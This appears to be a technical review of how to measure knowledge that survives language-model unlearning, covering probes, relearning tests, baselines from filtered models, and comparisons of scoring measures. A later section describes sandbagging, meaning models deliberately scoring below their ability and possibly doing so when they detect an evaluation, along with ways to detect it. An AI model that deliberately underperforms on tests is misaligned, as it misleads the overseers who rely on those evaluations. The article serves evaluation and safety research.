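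The name "conformal unlearning" also covers a method for language models that removes no knowledge. In *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026), a second program checks each response for forbidden information and sends it back for rewriting if it finds any. The method uses conformal prediction to set the maximum number of rewrites so that an acceptable response should appear at a chosen rate. The model's weights do not change, so a tester who could read its logits would find the same option probabilities as before, and therefore the same conformal sets.

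## Internal representations and relearning

The partial model's probability of 0.44 for Astana may be all that remains of its knowledge, or unlearning may be suppressing a fuller answer. Tests that use only the model's answers cannot distinguish between these possibilities. A tester who has the model's weights can also read its activations with a small classifier, called a probe, or train the model again and measure how quickly the knowledge returns.

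### How a probe works

A tester could use a probe on the Kazakhstan question as follows:

1. Give the model questions about the capitals of other countries, each followed by a right or wrong answer, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train the probe to predict from the activations whether the answer was right. A linear probe uses the formula

   p(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

   where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b, so the model itself does not change.
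3. Give the model the Kazakhstan question with each of the four cities in turn, and use the probe to score each city.

If Astana gets the highest score although the model answers "Almaty", the activations contain information that the answer does not reflect.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found this pattern in ordinary models. The researchers trained one probe to predict the right answer and another to predict the model's choice. The first probe was consistently right more often than the model, and the second probe's agreement with the model's choice often exceeded 90%. The activations therefore encoded both the right answer and the model's choice, which sometimes differed.

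### Knowledge that models do not express

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much more a model knows than it expresses. They pair every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and define knowledge as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

On a four-option question, K is the same as the answer-until-correct score.

The scores can come from a model's outputs or from a probe. Gekhman and colleagues tried three output scores: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability corrected for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is right. A model has hidden knowledge if a probe gives a clearly higher average K than any output score.

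The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and who wrote particular books. Each question has a single answer that is hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another language model to mark them, and added the reference answer if it was not in the sample.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma's candidate list had two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

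| Score | Highest-ranked answer | Pairs in the right order | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, corrected for length | BMW | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "True" | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The probe gave a higher average K than the best output score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40% (for example, a K of 0.84 compared with 0.60). It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

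On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts. Excluding questions where the model had given the right answer in other words lowers this to 7.2%. Luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases. On the spouse questions, the models produced more than 200 different wrong answers per question on average, so random scoring would seldom rank the right one first. Repeated sampling can therefore miss knowledge that a model holds, even with very many samples.

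The size of the gap is less certain. The researchers trained each probe on 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, while the output scores had no such training, and this may account for some of the difference. To keep the probe from learning the test answers, they removed questions that appeared in both the training and test sets and, for spouses, training questions that gave away a test answer in reverse. None of the models had undergone unlearning, so the 40% is weak evidence of how much knowledge unlearning leaves behind.

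A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than the model's own knowledge, such as how easy a question is. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) tested for this by using probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, from either its own activations or another model's. Across all the questions, the other model's activations usually worked about as well, partly because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions. On the questions where they differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Testers should therefore run the same probe on a reference model before crediting the unlearned model with knowledge. The result does not overturn Gekhman and colleagues' finding, because these probes predicted success from the question alone and did not rank answers.

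### Information shared before and after unlearning

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used probes to compare a model before and after unlearning. Their probes predict whether a text belongs to the forget set, the material that the developer wants removed. A perfect prediction is worth one bit if half of the texts belong to it. They split the information in each model's activations into parts:

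information in the original model = erased + shared

information in the unlearned model = new + shared

One way to estimate the information two models share is to train a probe on each model and require both probes to make the same predictions. The better these predictions are, the more information the models share. A more powerful probe might find more, so the estimate is a lower bound.

The table gives their results for Llama on TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on material the model should retain. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

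| Method | Erased (bits) | Shared (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retraining without the forget set | not reported | 0.002 | |

The near-zero figure for the retrained model suggests that the probes were not simply identifying the texts by their content. The first two columns should add up to the same total for every method, since all of them started from the same original model, but the totals range from 0.63 to 0.89. The figures are therefore more useful for ranking methods than as exact amounts.

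Goel and colleagues also compared shared information with how well two known techniques reversed the unlearning. The correlation was 0.60 to 0.71 for further training and 0.45 to 0.56 for a technique that edits activations. A standard test of whether a text was in the training data had lower correlations, at 0.39 to 0.51 for further training and 0.24 to 0.44 for editing activations.

Recognising a text from the forget set is different from knowing the facts in it. A model trained to refuse questions about certain people has to tell those people apart from others, so its activations could encode that distinction even if the model had lost every fact about them. Goel and colleagues list their measure's focus on membership in the forget set as a limitation. The measure can flag a model for closer testing, but a tester who wants to know whether the model still favours Astana needs a probe trained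 on right and wrong answers.

### Savings in human memory

Psychologists have long used relearning to detect memories that people cannot express. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the method in 1885. In its original form,

savings = (trials to learn − trials to relearn) / trials to learn

Someone who needed ten trials to learn a list and six to relearn it a month later has savings of 40%.

It is hard to compare this percentage with a recognition score, and people may relearn faster just because they are practised at the task. In 1971, Thomas Nelson introduced a version that avoids both problems. People learn pairs, such as a number and a noun, and return weeks later for a memory test. They then study some of the pairs they missed in the original form, and others with the numbers and nouns shuffled. Savings is the difference in later recall:

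savings = share of unchanged pairs recalled − share of shuffled pairs recalled

Nelson (1978) found savings even for pairs that people had neither recalled nor recognised. The participants had learned the pairs by recalling them, which may have put the recognition test at a disadvantage. For *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (1980), Groninger and Groninger therefore had 35 students learn 20 pairs through recognition. The students returned two to four weeks later, took both tests and studied the new list once.

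| Result before relearning | Unchanged pairs recalled | Shuffled pairs recalled | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither recalled nor recognised | 38.3% | 25.3% | 13.0 points |
| Recognised but not recalled | 60.0% | 27.3% | 32.7 points |

Groninger and Groninger concluded that savings is the more sensitive measure. But their recognition test asked students to match all 20 numbers to 20 nouns and recorded only the match they chose. A student who had narrowed a number down to two nouns could still fail, like the half-knowing model. Some of the savings may therefore come from partial knowledge that an elimination test would also have found. (Feeling-of-knowing judgments predict relearning too, as Nelson and colleagues found.)

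### Relearning in models

When testing a model, a reference model that never learned the material can take the place of the shuffled pairs:

savings = 1 − (training needed by the unlearned model / training needed by the reference model)

Without the reference, the amount of training is hard to interpret, because even an ignorant model will learn the material eventually.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) made this comparison in *Erased, but Not Gone*, using image classifiers meant to forget one class of CIFAR-10 images. As a reference, they trained ten models from scratch without that class. They then trained each model on five images from the class until it recognised at least 90% of unseen images from it.

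| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | |

Savings were about 35% for SSD and 66% for POUR-D, using the midpoint of each range. Both models had scored almost zero on the forgotten class, so this difference was not visible in their accuracy. SCRUB appears to have savings of 90%, but by then the model could no longer recognise any other class, so its relearning speed is not good evidence of memory.

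Yong and colleagues also measured how similar each model's activations were to those of the retrained models. On a scale where 1 means an exact match, Amnesiac scored 0.09 on images of the forgotten class and SSD scored 0.60, compared with 0.80 for another retrained model. Amnesiac never recovered the class despite its low score, so unusual activations alone are not a measure of residual knowledge.

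In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues give the clearest evidence that relearning can reveal knowledge that doesn't show in a model's outputs. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference until the two gave nearly identical output probabilities. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same reference, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. The result was the same when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division.

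These models would have had nearly the same option probabilities, elimination scores and conformal sets, because all three depend on the outputs. The experiment concerned broad skills in small models, so it does not show how much an unlearned model retains of a single fact.

Fast relearning is stronger evidence that a model still has the knowledge than slow relearning is that the knowledge is gone. Some unlearning methods are designed to make further training harder, so a model treated with one of them could relearn slowly while still holding the knowledge.

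### Training on some facts and testing others

A basic problem with relearning tests is that training a model on a forgotten fact also teaches it that fact. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger avoided this by splitting the forgotten facts into two groups, retraining the model on one, and testing it on the other. If the model's answers improve on the facts it was not retrained on, that knowledge should already have been in its weights.

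The method works only if the facts are independent. Suppose a tester retrains a model on the capitals of Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, then asks for the capital of Kazakhstan in a question whose four options include Tashkent and Bishkek. The model can rule out those two because it has just learned that they belong to other countries, even if it retains nothing about Kazakhstan.

Deeb and Roger used facts such as the years of twentieth-century events, along with a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. They retrained Llama 3 8B on 628 questions, tested it on 157 others, and calculated

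recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, as long as unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. The paper concludes that most of the information was still in the weights.

The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 65%, a rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 57%. Subtracting the 25% expected from chance from both scores would lower the share of knowledge recovered to about 80%.

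Two checks support the method. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned a set of invented birth years, it scored 31.2% on held-out people. This is slightly above chance, but it is the best result from several training settings, and picking the best result raises the score even of a model that is only guessing. They also built a model that was likely to be hiding birth years it had learned, by restricting which layers each stage of training could change. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 83% after retraining, so the test detected the hidden knowledge.

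Unlearning seemed to work better on birth years that a model had learned in a short extra round of training. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model that knew none of the birth years would have about the same recovery rate. The rate was still high for RMU.

Using probes, Goel and colleagues ranked these methods in the opposite order, with less information left after RMU than after gradient difference. They also tested knowledge of invented people that the model had learned about in an extra round of training. The studies used different facts and settings, so their results may not contradict each other. But Deeb and Roger point out that probes tend to score poorly on RMU models even though prompts can still elicit the knowledge. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that knowledge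 has been removed.

### Controls that separate revealing from teaching

Later work found that training a model on some facts can help it answer questions about others, even when the facts are supposed to be independent. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU questions existed, on questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although it could not have known the answers. They concluded that the questions share cues. An unlearned model could improve for the same reason, and a tester might mistake the gain for recovered knowledge.

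A tester can correct for this by giving a reference model exactly the same retraining and subtracting its gain. If an unlearned model rises from 26% to 60% and the reference rises from 26% to 33%, cues and practice can explain 7 percentage points of the gain, and the other 27 probably come from residual knowledge. Filtered models like those of O'Brien and colleagues could serve as the reference. The tester should also score both answer letters and answer text, because the two can disagree after retraining.

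Another approach is to retrain on text that contains nothing about the forgotten subject and so cannot teach it. *BLUR* (2025) tested texts of varying relevance and found that more relevant texts restored forgotten answers more fully. Even meaningless filler text helped a little, and that small gain is easier to attribute to knowledge left in the model than the larger gains are. The wording of the text can matter more than its topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), sentences about different people in the same form as the forgotten ones restored the answers, while sentences about the same people in a different form did not. This would be expected if unlearning had mainly suppressed a way of answering, although similar wording could also carry the kind of cues that Feng and colleagues found.

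A tester can also compare forgotten facts with facts that the model never learned. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) taught small models made-up facts and then applied various unlearning methods. It measured how much the likelihood of each fact had changed from the base model, which had learned none of them. General damage should affect both kinds of fact, so a higher likelihood for the forgotten ones suggests residual knowledge. Some unlearned models closely matched a retrained reference on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings, the forgotten facts were still about 17 times as likely as if the models had never learned them.

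The comparison correctly flagged all 45 models that had not undergone unlearning and cleared 44 of 45 retrained references. But it uses only outputs, and just lowering the logits of the right answers by a fixed amount let a model pass Yang and Yeung's full set of output tests in 12 of 45 cases. Yang and Yeung also found that retraining the same reference again could change a fact's likelihood by a factor of about 2.5, so a tester needs several reference models to know how large a difference is meaningful.

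Prompts can also supply knowledge. Feng and colleagues estimate that a 100-token prompt optimised by software can carry at most about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the right answers to 55% of the WMDP biology questions. A prompt optimised on fewer than ten questions is unlikely to hold the answers to all the others, but it could still contain general cues.

Calderon and colleagues found that letting models reason before they answer, which adds no outside information, recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) instead gives the model a small hint, the first token of the right answer. If the question asks for the capital of Kazakhstan, the hint might be "Ast". A model could complete the name from spelling alone, so the researchers also try the first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and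 equally likely under the model. The test gives evidence of stored knowledge only if the model responds differently to the right first token than to the wrong ones.

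## How the measures compare and what can mislead them

The table below gives the four example models' scores under each measure that depends on option probabilities. On a four-option question, the half-knowing model has ruled out two distractors and the ignorant model none, so a good measure of partial knowledge should put the half-knowing model clearly ahead.

| Measure | Knowing | Half-knowing | Ignorant (average) | Misinformed | Detects the half-knowing model? |
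|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-answer accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | No |
| Coombs elimination score | +3 | +2 | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| Answer-until-correct score | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | Over many questions |
| Gardner-Medwin confidence mark | +3 | 0 | 0.25 | −6 | No |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 1.77 | Yes |
| Information over chance (bits) | +1.86 | +0.85 | 0 | −3.64 | Yes |
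| Probability of the right answer | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Rank of the right answer | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | Over many questions |
| Margin over the best distractor | +3.41 | −0.04 | 0 | −3.81 | No |
| At least one right pick in 16 samples | over 99% | over 99% | 99% | 28% | No |
| Conformal ratio (cut-off of 0.10) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | Yes |

All the successful measures use the same four probabilities, so a tester who has recorded those can calculate every measure with almost no extra work. Feeling-of-knowing judgments, probes and relearning have no row because their results can't be calculated from the option probabilities.

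The table assumes that a model's knowledge is the same on every question. Real models mix partial knowledge with confident errors, and the measures differ in how heavily they penalize an error. The earlier model that half-knew 81% of the answers and was misinformed about the rest averaged zero bits, like the ignorant model. Its Coombs score averaged +1.43 because Coombs's rule never deducts more than three points. A tester who reports both scores is less likely to miss such a model.

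### Access, cost and cooperation

The measures also differ in what the tester needs. In the next table, "cooperation" means how much the result depends on the model trying to answer.

| Method | Access | Work | Answer key | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted elimination or stated probabilities | Text | One or more replies per question | Yes | High |
| Feeling-of-knowing judgments | Text | One short reply per question | Only for a sample | High |
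| Repeated sampling | Text | About 100 replies per question | Yes | Medium |
| Scores from option probabilities | Logits | Four passes per question, with the options rotated | Yes | Lower |
| Conformal sets | Logits | The same, plus a few hundred calibration questions | Yes | Lower |
| Probes | Weights | A few passes per question, plus about 2,000 labelled questions for training | Yes | Low |
| Relearning | Weights | Retraining the model and a reference model | Yes | Low |

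Logits are useful even when sampling is possible. With the compute needed to sample one question 100 times, a tester could read the exact option probabilities for about 25 questions.

Relearning takes the most compute of any method, mainly because of the reference model. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on text about hazardous subjects in about 17 hours on two H200 processors, but training one of those models in the first place took about five days on 128 H100s, even though it is small.

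Reading a model's logits gets around a simple refusal, but no method is fully independent of the model's cooperation. A model that was deliberately answering badly would also produce misleading logits, because its answers are generated from those logits.

### What a model without the knowledge scores

A model can favour the right option without knowing the fact, because it reasons well or because the wording of the options reveals the answer. A model that lacks the knowledge therefore often scores above chance. For hazardous biology, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models give the best available estimate of that score.

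To build their filter, the researchers had a language model pull scientific terms from 15,231 papers close to the hazardous subject. They kept the 6,178 terms that were specific enough to those papers. In a test, the list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. They then trained models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They stopped training when the unfiltered model scored about 50% on the WMDP biology questions.

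The researchers showed three other language models the answer options from WMDP without the questions, to find out how many a model could guess. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. One of them probably could not have memorised the test, since its training data ended before WMDP came out. The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly, leaving 868.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 questions |
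|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strict filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Milder filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Even on the 868 harder questions, the filtered models scored about nine points above chance, with a margin of error of about three points. Some of these questions must still contain cues, because the researchers removed only the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly from the options alone. Subtracting those 405 from each model's correct answers leaves options-only scores of 27% to 34% on the remaining questions. That range probably understates how much the cues help, since the researchers used the same three models to choose the subset.

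General reasoning probably contributes too. The filtered models did well on a separate 1,000-question biology test when the prompt included a summary of the relevant paper, so they could still reason about the subject. The filter may also have missed some hazardous text.

The answer-text test hides the options, so the researchers dropped 197 questions that make no sense without them. On the remaining 1,076, the filtered models scored at chance. This suggests that most of their above-chance score on the multiple-choice test came from comparing the options. The format also changed which safeguard looked best. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text, gave lower scores than filtering on multiple choice but higher ones on answer text.

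The filtered models might also have scored lower because filtering had removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on 98,764 harmless examples. Both improved by only about two percentage points on the 868 questions, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the difference between them.

### Using the baselines

These results suggest that Li and colleagues' three unlearned models scored lower than a model ignorant of the material would, perhaps because RMU also disrupted their ability to reason about biology or use cues. The unlearned models scored between 30.7% and 34.0% on the full biology test, while both filtered models scored about 40%. This comparison is rough because the models differ in size and training.

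*SHRED* reaches a similar conclusion about the cybersecurity questions. It estimates that the text supplied for unlearning teaches the answers to only 10% to 15% of them, and that RMU lowers scores further by disrupting reasoning about the whole subject. The estimate is very rough because it comes from a close reading of five questions.

If an unlearned model and a reference model both score about 35% on the 868 questions, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, or somewhat less if the tester compares the two models question by question.

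If there is no reference model, the tester can give the unlearned model an options-only test, which leaves out the questions. If the model averages 0.40 bits over chance with the questions and 0.25 bits without them, the questions add 0.15 bits. But subtracting the options-only score also removes any partial knowledge the model used to spot a false statement among the options. Filtering lowered accuracy by 24 points (strict filter) or 17 points (milder filter) on the guessable questions, but by only about nine points on the others, so guessing from the options seems to depend partly on knowledge of the subject.

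### Retraining filtered models

Filtered models also show how slowly a model should learn hazardous material when it starts with no knowledge of it. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens on the papers that Li and colleagues had supplied for unlearning. The filtered models resisted this retraining better than those protected by circuit breaking. Earlier safeguards applied after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 300 million tokens is not a large amount in absolute terms.

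If a model that lacks the knowledge gains little from training on 300 million tokens of directly relevant text, then a model that recovers the knowledge within a few hundred steps of a relearning test almost certainly had it already.

The researchers also retrained the models on Wikipedia text, which teaches almost nothing about the hazardous subject. The filtered models' scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The hazardous knowledge that returned must already have been in the weights.

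A higher score after retraining can be a false sign of residual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also wrote false versions of the hazardous papers and trained filtered models on them. They expected scores to fall, but the scores often rose. Text with wrong facts should not teach a model the right answers, so the researchers suspect that the training made the models better at using cues in the questions.

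### Low scores from models that still know

A low score can be just as misleading, and the simplest cause is refusal. To see what lies behind it, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, moved activations from one model into another. They used an original model that knew a set of invented facts, an unlearned version and a reference model that had never learned the facts. For each fact, they proceeded as follows:

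1. Run the original model on the question and record how likely it finds the right answer.
2. Replace its activations at one layer with those of the reference model, and measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations.
4. Divide the fall in step 3 by the fall in step 2. Zero means that the unlearned model's activations still carry the knowledge, and one means that they carry no more than the reference model's.
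5. Average the results over the layers, giving more weight to those where the fall in step 2 was larger.

One model the researchers trained to say "I don't know" scored 0.08 on average, so it had kept nearly all the knowledge. The exception was yes-or-no questions, where it scored 0.62.

Loss of calibration can also hide knowledge. Suppose unlearning shrinks the differences between the half-knowing model's logits to a tenth of their size, so that its probabilities become 0.28, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.22. Its information score falls from 0.85 to 0.16 bits, and a conformal set with a cut-off of 0.10 now includes every option, as it would for the ignorant model. The Coombs score stays at +2 because the two distractors the model had ruled out are still below 0.25.

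General damage is harder to recognise from the hazardous questions alone. One useful control is to test the model on a subject that the developer did not try to remove. Feng and colleagues tested models on WMDP's chemistry questions, which none of their unlearning had targeted. The RMU model scored about as well as the original when it had to choose an option, while the NPO models scored lower. Some of NPO's effect on biology was therefore probably general damage.

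The other control is to put the answer in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models with circuit breaking often failed biology questions even when the prompt contained the information needed. A model that cannot use an answer in its prompt may fail the ordinary test even if it retains the knowledge being tested.

Tests that require a written answer can miss knowledge that a recognition test would detect. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, then continued training them on unrelated ones. The models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to judge whether a given answer was right declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

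The researchers also trained the models on replacement answers. The models then wrote the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. Unlearning methods that train a model on substitute answers could have the same effect, so a tester should check whether the model still accepts the original answer.

### Feigned ignorance and scores below chance

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with people who fake memory loss, and one of their methods is symptom validity testing, in which the examinee answers multiple-choice questions. Someone who has really forgotten will score near chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the examinee knows the answers and is avoiding them.

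Suppose a model gets 12 of 100 four-option questions right. Blind guessing would give 25 on average, and the probability of 12 or fewer is

P(X ≤ 12) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(100 − k), for k from 0 to 12

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions are right. The result is about 0.001, so a guesser would do this badly only once in a thousand tests. A tester who accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm could flag any score of 17 or less.

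A model would have an even chance of being flagged if it knew and avoided about 32 of the 100 answers. With two options per question, the limit would be 41 correct answers and the model would need to avoid only about 18, because each avoided answer would lower its expected score by half a mark instead of a quarter. Clinical tests also commonly use two options. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes a well-known example, the Test of Memory Malingering, in which people study 50 drawings and then pick each one out from a pair. In *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020) calculated which scores guessing could plausibly produce on tests with two to ten options and up to 100 questions.

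*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method catches 40% to 60% of people who fake in laboratory studies and correctly clears about 95% of genuine cases. Nearly half of those who fake mix right and wrong answers to stay near chance. In the paper's experiment, 73 students used this strategy while pretending to be colour-blind, and their total scores looked like guessing. When every trial looked equally difficult, some of them could be detected from the order of their answers, because people switch between right and wrong more often than chance would produce. A language model may not do the same.

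In *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), three small language models were told to underperform on ten-option questions in four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below the 10% expected by chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, mostly shifted its answers towards the letters E and F. On physics questions where the right answer was E, it scored 33 points higher than when answering honestly.

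The two models that ignored the instruction could still avoid right answers. When Cacioli asked them to pick the least likely option, their accuracy fell as low as 2.4%. Larger models might sandbag this way without such a specific request, but Cacioli did not test any.

A sudden preference for certain answer letters may be a better sign of sandbagging in small models than a score below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) proposes shuffling the options to see whether the preference follows the letter or the content. It also warns that a sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the spread of letters expected from one that doesn't know the answers. Unlearning itself can create letter preferences, so such a preference is harder to interpret in an unlearned model.

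A model can score below chance because it deliberately avoids the right answers, but also because of misinformation, the unlearning itself or tempting distractors. If a reference model also scores well below chance on the same questions, the distractors are the likely cause. If only the unlearned model scores that low, it probably retains some information about the answers, whether or not it is avoiding them deliberately.

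Another approach looks for unlikely patterns in which questions a model gets right. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated the difficulty of safety-test questions from the results of up to 192 models. They used the formula

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones fits this formula poorly.

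The researchers told models to be as cautious as possible on either all or only some of the questions in a test of harmful requests. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, their check caught at least 80% of the cases in which models changed their behaviour on only some questions, but it largely missed models that changed it on all of them. Comparing a model with its own earlier results can catch those models, but would not work after unlearning, which is supposed to lower the score.

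Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models may sandbag when they detect an evaluation. Cacioli cites 2024 research in which some models strategically underperformed without being told to. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model answers a hazardous-knowledge test as it would answer an ordinary user, particularly if the questions come from a well-known benchmark.

### An experiment with known doses

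None of these comparisons can show which measure is most accurate, because nobody knows how much partial knowledge remains in an unlearned model. An experiment with harmless invented facts could settle this.

1. Write four-option questions about invented places, such as the capital of a country that does not exist.
2. Train several groups of models on different amounts of information. One group learns nothing relevant, one learns enough to rule out a single distractor, one learns enough to rule out two, and one learns the answer. Another group learns a wrong answer.
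3. Give every measure the same computing budget, including the cost of any calibration or retraining.
4. Set each measure's threshold so that it flags 5% of the models that learned nothing relevant.
5. Compare how often each measure detects the other groups.
6. Apply several unlearning methods to the models that learned the answers, and repeat the measurements.

Poizner and colleagues did something similar with students, giving them fact sheets that ruled out a set number of options. A fair comparison gives each measure the same amount of computation, because almost any measure improves with more. It also sets the same false-alarm rate for each, because a measure that flags every model would detect all the partial knowledge and be useless.

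Several studies have carried out parts of this experiment. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested 12 measures on 30 models that had learned about invented authors and 30 that had not. They scored each measure by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen model with the knowledge above a randomly chosen one without it. Truth Ratio, which compares the likelihood of right and wrong answers, scored 0.95. ROUGE, which counts how much of the right answer's wording appears in the model's reply, scored 0.79.

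Lee and colleagues repeated the test with 20 measures and similar sets of models. Their activation-patching score, which they designed themselves, came first at 0.97, followed by Truth Ratio at 0.95. The probability of the right answer alone scored 0.82 and ROUGE 0.72. Truth Ratio is the closest of these to the measures of partial knowledge, and its result suggests that comparing right answers with wrong ones is worthwhile. However, it became unreliable when Lee and colleagues retrained unlearned models on the forgotten facts. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends this kind of test to models that handle both images and text.

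These tests mostly compare models that learned all the facts with models that learned none. Lee and colleagues also tested models that had never seen 10% or 50% of the facts, and for the smallest model their score rose to 0.15 and 0.50. Their test varied how many facts a model knew, but not how well it knew each one. With only 30 models in the group without the knowledge, one false alarm makes the false-alarm rate 3%. A tester would need at least 59 such models with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%.

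In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) come closest to giving models a known amount of knowledge of each fact. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch and inserted chosen texts 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, leaving others out at random. The texts include invented biographies and questions from multiple-choice tests. Matching models trained without the insertions can serve as references. The number of repetitions does not directly measure partial knowledge, but varying it should produce facts that a model knows well, slightly or not at all.

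No one seems to have done the full comparison. *OpenUnlearning* and its successors include no elimination scores, feeling-of-knowing judgments or conformal sets, and they do not hold compute equal. Wei and colleagues have released their models and data, so other researchers could start this comparison without training their own models.

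## How partial knowledge can help an adversary

A model's partial knowledge can give an adversary, someone who wants to cause harm, a shorter list of candidate answers. How much this helps depends on whether the adversary can check each candidate, try again after a mistake, or find the missing piece elsewhere.

### A lock with ten settings

For example, a lock with ten settings of four positions each has 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. If a model with partial knowledge correctly rules out two positions on every setting, 2^10 = 1,024 combinations remain.

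If the lock gives no sign of progress until all ten settings are right, a person has to test whole combinations. If each setting clicks in the right position, the person can solve the settings one at a time, averaging 2.5 tries per setting without the model's hints and 1.5 with them. The average number of tries is (N + 1)/2 for N equally likely candidates. The table also covers locks that confirm two or five settings together.

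| Settings tested together | Average tries without hints | Average tries with hints | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 524,289 | 513 | about 1,000 times |
| Five | 1,025 | 33 | 31 times |
| Two | 42.5 | 12.5 | 3.4 times |
| One | 25 | 15 | 1.7 times |

The hints are the same in every row. Hints save the most work when the person must get many steps right before getting any feedback, because the savings on each step multiply. When each step gives its own feedback, the savings only add up, and the task is easy even without hints.

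Simon (1962) used a similar lock in *The Architecture of Complexity* to show how much feedback matters. Opening a safe with ten dials of 100 positions each would take about fifty billion billion tries on average, but only 500 on average if each dial clicked when turned to the correct position.

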